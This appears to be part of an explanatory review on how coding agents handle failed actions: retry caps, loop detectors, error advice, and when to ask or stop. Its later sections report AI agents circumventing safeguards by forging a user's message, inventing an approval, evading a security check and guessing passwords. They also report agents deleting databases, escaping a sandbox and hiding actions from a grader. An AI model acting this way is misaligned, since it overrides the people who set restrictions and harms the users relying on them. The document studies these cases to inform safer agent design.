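Retry loops made up 17% of the bugs in the two coding agents and 5% of those in the two frameworks. These are shares of bug reports, so they don't show how often the agents loop. The researchers also kept only reports that had attracted enough discussion, with one threshold for the two coding agents and a separate one for each framework.

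Part of the difference comes from how the products handle errors. In 19 of the 33 loops, the model triggered the loop by passing an unexpected argument to a tool. Such arguments caused a crash in 11 of 12 LangChain cases, but a retry loop in 13 of 29 Gemini-CLI cases. LangChain's low loop rate may therefore only mean that its agents get fewer chances to recover.

Users and developers often disagreed about where to fix these bugs. In 66% of the reports, users proposed a change to the harness or blamed it. Developers changed the harness in 24% of cases and attributed the problem to the model in 15%. Some of the changes removed the cause of the failure, as when LangChain's developers made a yes-or-no parser accept the answer "Not relevant (NO)". A more tolerant parser would also make LiteRAG's loop start less often, but only a limit would guarantee that it ends.

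### Limits on attempts and spending

Most agent frameworks let developers cap the number of steps. Hou and colleagues recommend limits on turns, retries, time and the size of the message history. A cap has to cover the whole loop, including any reruns. For example, a cap of 10 model calls per attempt doesn't limit the total if another program reruns the agent until a second model approves the result. If that program also stops after five attempts, the agent can make at most 50 calls.

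A cap on attempts also treats a quick web request like a ten-minute deployment. A limit on time or money avoids this problem.

A retry cap doesn't show why an action failed, and if the user simply restarts the agent, it may repeat the same attempts. A cap is more useful if reaching it triggers a check. In the earlier deployment example, a harness that opened the log after the first failed retry instead of the third would save 14 minutes on average, even if the model would never have opened the log itself.

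### Detecting repeated actions

A loop detector can interrupt repeated calls long before an agent reaches a general cap. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes one in the coding agent OpenDev. The harness computes a fingerprint from each tool call's name and arguments and stores the last 20. If the same fingerprint appears three times, the harness skips the call and adds a warning to the context. If the agent makes the same call again, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui explains that the harness pauses because a model can ignore a warning but can't bypass a pause.

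Warnings alone can end some loops. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses with open models, the harness issued 14 warnings, and 12 of them ended the loop. The other two loops ran until they hit a cap on calls. Loops in this system were probably easy to end, because the model had not recognised that it was done and the harness only had to make it write a summary. An agent with a failed deployment also needs a new idea about the cause of the failure.

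#### False alarms

Agents often have good reason to repeat an action, such as checking on a deployment or running the same tests after each edit. OpenDev's detector ignores results, so it would flag both. The *DeLoop* rule of Chen and colleagues flags repeated actions only if their results also match. The table applies both rules to some typical cases.

| Behaviour | Flagged if only calls must match | Flagged if results must match too |
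|---|---|---|
| Three identical deployments fail with the same message | Yes | Yes |
| Three identical deployments fail, and each message includes the time | Yes | No |
| The same tests run after three edits, with different results | Yes | No |
| Three status checks return "in progress" | Yes | Yes |
| The agent tries a different useless repair each time | No | No |

Developers could reduce false alarms by exempting status checks, as long as a time limit still applies, and by restarting the count whenever the agent edits a file between tests. OpenDev's two stages also limit the harm from false alarms, because an unnecessary warning delays only one call, while an unnecessary pause can leave an agent idle all night if nobody answers. *AgentLoop* (2026) is less strict and lets an agent use the same tool again. It tracks which parts of a request the agent has already answered and treats repetition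 as one signal in deciding whether to continue, answer or stop.

A detector has to compare what actions mean to catch an agent that varies its useless repairs. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a model judge whether one stretch of a run repeats the stretch before it without making progress. This took about 85 seconds, longer than any of their nine other checks, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of stretches, from 45 for ten stretches to 190 for 20. That delay is reasonable if it avoids another ten-minute deployment, but not if it only avoids a short web request. The verdicts also aren't very reliable. Across all ten kinds of failure, the system named the right kind in only 42% to 46% of runs with planted errors.

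### Error messages that say whether a retry could help

The harness can also do part of the diagnosis itself. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sorted tool errors into kinds and added a sentence of advice for three of them:

| Kind of error | Example | Advice to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The service is temporarily unavailable | Make the same call again |
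| Fixable | A required value is empty | Correct the value and call again |
| Unrecoverable | The service refuses access | Stop and tell the user |

They gave no advice on ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, because the right action depends on the situation.

Without advice, five of six open models repeated the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases, so they usually retried too little. Five of the six chose the right action more often when the tool's output included the advice. Because the advice states what to do, this result shows that the models can follow a diagnosis but does not show whether they can make one.

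In real use, the harness has to identify the type of error from its text. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the researchers' rules led to the right advice for only 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. Even so, the success rate on tasks with explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. When the software was given the type of each fault, the success rate was another 17 to 19 points higher. On a second benchmark, the advice made no measurable difference.

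In another test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the advice, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent averaged 7.7 requests with one Qwen model and wrote a file of made-up results in a third of the runs. With another Qwen model, it averaged 3.8 requests and wrote such a file in half of the runs. Each model attempted only six tasks, so these rates are uncertain, but a clear message that a retry can't work may prevent invented results as well as wasted requests.

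### When the first attempt may have worked

After a timeout, it is unclear whether the agent's action took effect. Woo and colleagues warn that advice to retry is suitable only for calls that are safe to repeat. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified in two cases: when there is proof that the first call never ran, or when the service accepts an idempotency key, a label that lets it recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

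When the task offered both a valid key and a second key, GPT-5.6 Luna's choice depended on how the second key was described. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the description was "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

A harness can make this check itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that looks for the intended result before allowing a retry. Before repeating a payment, for example, it would check whether the charge already exists. Unlike a cap, this shows the agent whether the action worked, but if it didn't, the agent still has to find out why.

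#### Waiting between attempts

When a fault is transient, the harness can wait before it retries. Suppose a service rejects requests for 60 seconds, until a counter resets. Three immediate retries would all fail. If the harness waits one second and then doubles the wait each time, its retries come 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds after the first failure, and the sixth succeeds. Retrying every second would take about 60 requests.

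The harness can do all of this without calling the model, but it should then tell the model how many attempts failed, or that evidence is lost. LangChain and Google's agent software offer automatic retries. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues looked for controlled evaluations of such features and found none.

### Keeping or removing failed attempts

A harness can delete failed attempts from the context because they may lead to further errors, but this also deletes the evidence that they failed. Woo and colleagues compared deleting failed calls with keeping them, each time adding a note that described the failure and gave the advice. After an unrecoverable error, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the original history. When the harness removed the failed call and attached the note to the user's earlier message, the model stopped in 2% of cases. When the harness kept the call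 and put the note in a new message, the model stopped in all cases.

The position of the note explains most of this difference. When the note came in a new message, removing the failed call changed the average across all models by less than 4 points. But in histories from real coding sessions, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters chose the right action in 57.8% of cases with the failed call and 45.6% without it. A second model showed a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

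Woo and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gumaan of very small models, in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. A description of the failure written by the harness removed about three quarters of this effect, while deleting the attempt led to the most repeats. Together, these results favour a short, accurate record of each failure over a full transcript or no record. But a record can be too short to be useful. OpenDev cuts error messages to 200 characters to save space, which could remove the line that shows the cause.

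### A separate step for deciding what to do next

A more ambitious change is to separate the choice of the next action from the work itself. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a harness called the Meta-Reasoning Agent, in which a controller directs workers that carry out the task. The controller repeats four stages:

1. **Assess:** update a short summary of what the run has established.
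2. **Propose:** list possible next steps, without considering the remaining budget.
3. **Evaluate:** judge which step is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
4. **Dispatch:** write instructions for the workers and choose which earlier results they see, or end the run.

The third stage resembles a value-of-information calculation, except that the model compares the options in words rather than numbers. For example, if a proof depends on one doubtful lemma, the controller may choose to check that lemma instead of starting another proof.

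The main test was ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The researchers compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with a direct agent that had the same workers but chose each action in a single step from the full history. Each could make up to 1,200 model calls. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Model | Meta-Reasoning Agent | Direct agent | Developer's own coding agent |
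|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.5% | 63.7% | 58.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7% | 46.9% | – |

The Meta-Reasoning Agent also scored higher than the direct agent with all three models on three sets of reasoning problems. But it used at least 89% of its allowance with every model, while the direct agent with GPT-5.5 stopped after about 18%. Extra calls alone don't explain the gain, since the direct agent with Opus 4.8 improved by only 2.6 points when it went from 376 calls to 768. With a limit of 400 calls, the controller's overhead outweighed its benefit for Opus 4.8, and the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6% compared with the direct agent's 62.7%.

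A separate controller may be better than the workers at noticing that an approach has failed. When Gemini worked on proofs, the controller ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time. Ranking by the workers' own confidence was right 55% of the time, and chance would be 50%. But higher scores don't show that the agent retried less or diagnosed more, and the researchers did not test the four stages separately. On chess problems, the Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than the direct agent, apparently because further checking made it abandon correct answers.

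## Incidents and developers' safety tests

According to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultants, companies now let agents adjust live systems and carry out whole procedures by themselves. An agent with this access can do four kinds of harm if it retries or acts when it should have checked first.

| Harm | Example | Check that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
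| Mounting cost | The agent repeats a paid request that cannot succeed | Read the error and look at the input |
| Repeated side effect | A payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent pays again | Look for the first payment |
| Escalation | A system refuses access, and the agent finds another way in | Find out who set the restriction, and ask them |
| Single destructive act | The agent deletes a live database, believing it is a test copy | Confirm which database the command will reach |

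### Mounting costs and repeated side effects

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a financial-services company that used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts and allowed it to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a null marks a field without data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent then tried repeatedly to force a correction. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

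Churchill and Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, both rely on Mandiant's report, so the case rests on one source. Churchill attributes the incident to the company's lack of a hard spending limit, which would have halted the agent. Such a limit would have capped the bill, but the record would still have been corrupt.

By these figures, the agent made more than four calls per second, at about $3.30 each. If looking at the record costs as much as one more attempt, and a retry works 80% of the time when the fault is transient, then under the retry rule from decision theory the agent should retry first only if the probability of a transient fault is above 56%. Even an agent that was 99% sure of a transient fault after the first failure would fall below this threshold after three failed retries, and should then have looked at the record, roughly 15,000 calls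 before this agent stopped. A corrupted value doesn't repair itself between calls, whether the agent repeats the same correction or varies it.

Stopping would also have been informative, because if the transactions then recovered, the agent had probably been disrupting them. An agent that keeps working while it investigates can't easily tell the original fault from the effects of its own attempts.

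Evidence about repeated side effects comes more from tests than from incidents. Duplicates may be less likely than a deleted database to become public, because a company can refund the customer. In *RetryBench*, a misleading label usually led one model to choose the wrong key for a repeated request, a mistake that could make a real payment go through twice. Suppose a $500 payment times out, and in 30% of such cases the bank has already carried it out. Retrying immediately would overpay by $150 on average, while looking up the first payment may take a second. The company can usually recover a duplicate payment, but it can't unsend a duplicate message.

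### Single destructive acts

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent, running in the coding tool Cursor, took nine seconds. Nobody watching could have stepped in that quickly, so any effective check had to come before the command.

The agent's apology does not help to explain the deletion. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything". One reason to agree is that a model writes an apology like any other text, by continuing its context. If an angry user writes that the agent skipped a safety check, the agent will probably agree, whether or not this caused the deletion. The trajectory is better evidence, because it shows which commands the agent ran and what it had read before each one. The owner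 can usually tell what was lost, but may not know why the agent deleted it, and may prefer to blame the agent rather than the access it had.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a smaller case in which a user asked Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, to end a single evaluation job, and the model shut down others as well. Listing the affected jobs first would have exposed the mistake within seconds if the model had misjudged what its command covered, but would have made no difference if it knew and went ahead anyway.

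### Escalation after a block

A refused request looks much like any other failed action to an agent. But if somebody chose to block the request, the agent has no fault to repair. It can seek permission or look for a way around the block.

Anthropic's system cards, which describe its testing of new models, repeatedly discuss agents that push on past obstacles. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without asking for permission. Anthropic staff who tried Mythos Preview complained most often that it kept attempting a task despite obstacles that called for human involvement, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's card. In the severe incidents, the model generally took excessive measures on difficult tasks. A forum copy of the card's text, *claude mythos preview system card*,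 adds that all of these incidents involved earlier versions of the model, before some of the most effective training against such behaviour.

The most detailed cases are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September. These are the same model with different safeguards. An automated monitor searched records of the model's use inside the company, and found rare cases where the agent circumvented a restriction to finish a user's task:

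| What blocked the agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| A second agent refused to post a code review without a direct instruction from the user | Started another agent with a message written as if the user had sent it |
| A deletion required the user's explicit approval | Supplied a quotation from the user that the user had never written |
| The software that screens the agent's commands was out of service | Wrote a way around future outages and saved it for reuse |
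| A faulty security check stopped all its version-control commands | Reworded a routine command so that the check would not recognise it |

The harness blocked the first and last of these attempts. The third came from a version of the model shortly before the final one.

In the code review case, the agent correctly diagnosed the problem, noting in its reasoning that the second agent had refused because a message from a fellow agent did not count as the user's consent. The user had said only "post" and had not written the review. The agent could have asked the user to confirm, but it used its diagnosis to write a message that would get past the refusal. Training agents to find out why an action failed will therefore not prevent escalation by itself, because an agent that understands a restriction can also get around it more easily.

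The deletion is harder to judge. The agent needed the computing power that another job was using, and Anthropic mentions a message of approval from the user, so the user may have agreed to something. But the check required explicit approval, and the agent made up the wording of that approval. A request for approval protects the user only if the agent can't supply the answer itself. The harness can ensure this by collecting the approval directly from the user rather than through the agent.

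#### Guessing at a login screen

Anthropic found a much more common form of escalation while training Mythos 5.1. In some training tasks, the agent operated a computer through its screen and reached a login page without having been given a user name or password. Guessing common passwords sometimes worked and earned the agent a reward. In more extreme cases, it gave itself new means of access.

Anthropic then tested the behaviour in environments that had not rewarded it. All its production models tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious measures in about 20% of runs. The models could have reported that the login details were missing. But an outcome reward gives no credit for correctly reporting that a task is blocked, so training will favour guessing if it succeeds even occasionally.

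Anthropic concluded that around half of its computer-use environments either rewarded such workarounds or made them possible. It removed these environments from future training runs until it could improve them, and added others that discourage the behaviour. Its earlier checks had missed the problem partly because they used less capable models, which could not find some of the workarounds, so an environment that looked safe with one model can reward escalation in its successor.

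### How often it happens

Anthropic's rates range from less than 0.001% to 100%, mainly because they measure different things. The two rates for destructive actions come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card.

| Behaviour | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared to start other agents with permission checks switched off, in internal use | Fable 5.1 | Less than 0.001% of completions |
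| Circumvented a restriction, in internal use | Fable 5.1 | Less than 0.01% of completions |
| Used or looked for credentials it should not have, in training | Mythos 5.1 | 0.43% of episodes |
| Acted destructively in a test on production systems | Mythos Preview | 0.8% (Opus 4.5: 25.0%) |
| Acted destructively when continuing coding sessions | Mythos Preview | 18–25% (Opus 4.6: 40–48%) |
| Guessed login details | All production Claude models | 100% of runs with a login page and no details |

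A completion is normally a single response from the model, and a long run contains many. If one completion in 10,000 circumvented a restriction and each run had 100 completions, about 1% of runs would contain at least one such act, assuming the acts were independent. Anthropic gives its figure only as an upper limit, so the true share may be much lower. However, the figure leaves out any acts the monitor failed to detect.

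The low rates in ordinary use are also calculated over all completions, including those in which the agent met no restriction. An agent that met a restriction in one out of 20,000 completions and circumvented it every time would have an overall rate of only 0.005%. The login test measures what agents do after they are blocked, which is more relevant to anyone who relies on restrictions to contain an agent. But it covers only one kind of block, in tasks where the agent had been told to do something it could not do without logging in.

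Mythos Preview took destructive actions much less often than the older model in both tests. But its rate was more than twenty times as high in one test as in the other, so neither can be taken as its rate in ordinary use. Newer models have not improved in every respect. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than any earlier released model, but was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass required human approval. This comparison comes from an audit in which one model probed another in about 4,100 simulated sessions. Anthropic cautions that the audit's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios.

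These tests can also miss serious behaviour. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before staff could use it widely, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only in later use. In 2026, outside evaluators, rather than Anthropic's internal tests, caught incidents in which its models crossed boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also acknowledges that the audit covers very long runs relatively thinly. This gap matters for retries because a long run gives an agent more chances to fail repeatedly and then try something drastic.

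A still newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. The card has a section on impossible tasks, which are a good test of escalation because the correct response is to stop and say that the task can't be done.

All of these figures come from one developer. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 showed more aligned behaviour than other developers' models, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

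### Evidence from inside the models

Some destructive acts may not result from missing information. Anthropic's researchers look for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that tend to appear when a particular idea is involved. IST reports that they found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion in Mythos Preview while it was doing things it should not have done. In one training episode, the model's internal activity indicated that it was working out how to hide its actions from the grader, though its written reasoning did not mention this.

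Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions for a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. If so, reminding the model to check whether an action is allowed would achieve little in such cases, because it already has that information. Blocking such actions in the harness, or training that changes how the model weighs the restriction against the task, would address the cause more directly.

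However, "awareness" is an interpretation. A feature associated with rule-breaking could become active because the context mentions a rule, without the model considering the rule and deciding to break it. Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term plan to deceive people or evade oversight. The restrictions the agent circumvented were blocking the user's task, which suggests that it gives the task too much weight rather than that it has aims of its own.

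### When the check is the intrusion

An agent can also go too far while gathering information. One of Anthropic's partners tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other files. The agent could send programs to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used this connection to read files it should not have been able to reach. The earlier Fable 5 had done the same. Neither model hid what it had done or altered anything outside the test, and Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. A reward for gaining information might still have encouraged this behavior, because the files helped with the task.

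Such searches are common in training. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, a classifier flagged 20% to 28% of each model's episodes for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. In a separate comparison on coding tasks, only about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes earned a reward through cheating. Anthropic warns that whether an attempt is wrong often depends on the context. A programmer might use the same commands to search neighbouring folders for documentation, which is good diagnostic work, or for the answers to a test, which is not.

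Guessing a password can also be both an attempt at the task and a test of whether the account uses a common password. It is a good test by the measure of expected information gain, but that measure doesn't include whether the agent is entitled to the result or whether too many wrong guesses may lock the owner out of the account. Checks that use only what the agent already has permission to read, such as its own logs, the text of the refusal or a list of its own permissions, avoid most of these problems. When those checks don't settle the question, asking the owner is usually less intrusive than probing further.

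### What incident reports leave out

Incidents attract attention because they are dramatic, and an agent that checked for a backup before deleting anything would not have led to a headline like Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026). Such reports show that a kind of harm can occur, but they provide little evidence of how often it does or whether a missing check caused it.

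*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, draws on more than 7,200 public reports and identifies 344 verified cases of damage by agents in organisations between September 2023 and May 2026. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of them (55%). Outcomes across all 344 cases include deleted databases, unauthorised financial operations, runaway spending on software calls and service outages, so the accounting agent and PocketOS are not isolated examples.

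However, nobody knows how many agent runs produced these 344 cases, so damage could have been extremely rare. Many companies also don't disclose their failures, which would make the count too low, while Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage and has an interest in making the problem look large. The count would also rise as more companies used agents, even if each run became safer, so it can't show whether agents are becoming more or less reckless. Anthropic's repeated tests are better evidence of that, despite their limits.

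A second objection is that agents are useful largely because they persist. In most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the agent had recovered from at least one error, so an agent that stopped at every error would have failed most of those tasks. Staff at Anthropic praised Mythos Preview for handling wrong conclusions from other agents well. In the security check case, the agent was right that the check was malfunctioning, and the fault would have annoyed a person.

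But useful persistence mostly means trying another repair, reading another file or finding another approach within the same permissions. Bypassing the faulty check was different because the agent took over a decision that belonged to whoever had installed the check. The agent may have been right that the check was broken but wrong about what else it was there to stop. It could have reported the malfunction and continued with work that did not need version control. Developers can therefore discourage escalation without training agents to give up easily, if the reward distinguishes between agents trying a new approach and exceeding their permissions.

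### When to ask and when to stop

If agents asked about everything, they would save little work. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of destroying records that would take 600 minutes to recreate, and asking a person takes 5 minutes of their time. The agent can also run a half-minute check, such as looking for a backup of the records. The check raises an alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. The table covers the case where the person always decides correctly and waiting does no other harm.

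| Plan | Expected cost if 1% of actions are dangerous | Expected cost if 0.1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 6.0 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Always ask | 5.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| Check, and ask only after an alarm | 1.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

At the higher risk, combining a check with an occasional question is by far the best plan, and it interrupts the person in only about 6% of cases. At the lower risk, acting at once is slightly better. Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. If a person who receives constant requests approves half of the dangerous actions without reading them, always asking at the higher risk comes to 8 minutes, which is worse than never asking. The agent in an earlier section that was trained to ask clarifying questions could create this problem, because most of its questions were unnecessary.

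Asking a person is most valuable when they have information that no permitted check can reveal. An agent can often find out from a log that a system refused its request, but the log may not show whether the refusal was intended. Checks may also fail to reveal whether anyone still needs an old folder, or how much an hour of downtime would cost the business. The agent should include what it has already learned in its question, so that the person doesn't have to repeat the diagnosis. Someone asked only "May I proceed?" has to guess, but may be able to give a good answer in a few seconds if the agent explains that a planned deletion would affect three jobs, two of which belong to other people.

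If nobody is available, a blocked agent should normally leave the restriction in place, record what it tried and continue with any work that doesn't depend on it. Stopping altogether makes more sense when further attempts could spread the damage or destroy evidence of the cause. The accounting agent reached that point when its attempts began to disrupt live transactions. If waiting would cause harm, an agent that already has permission to take a reversible step, such as switching to a backup server, should do so before waiting for an answer.
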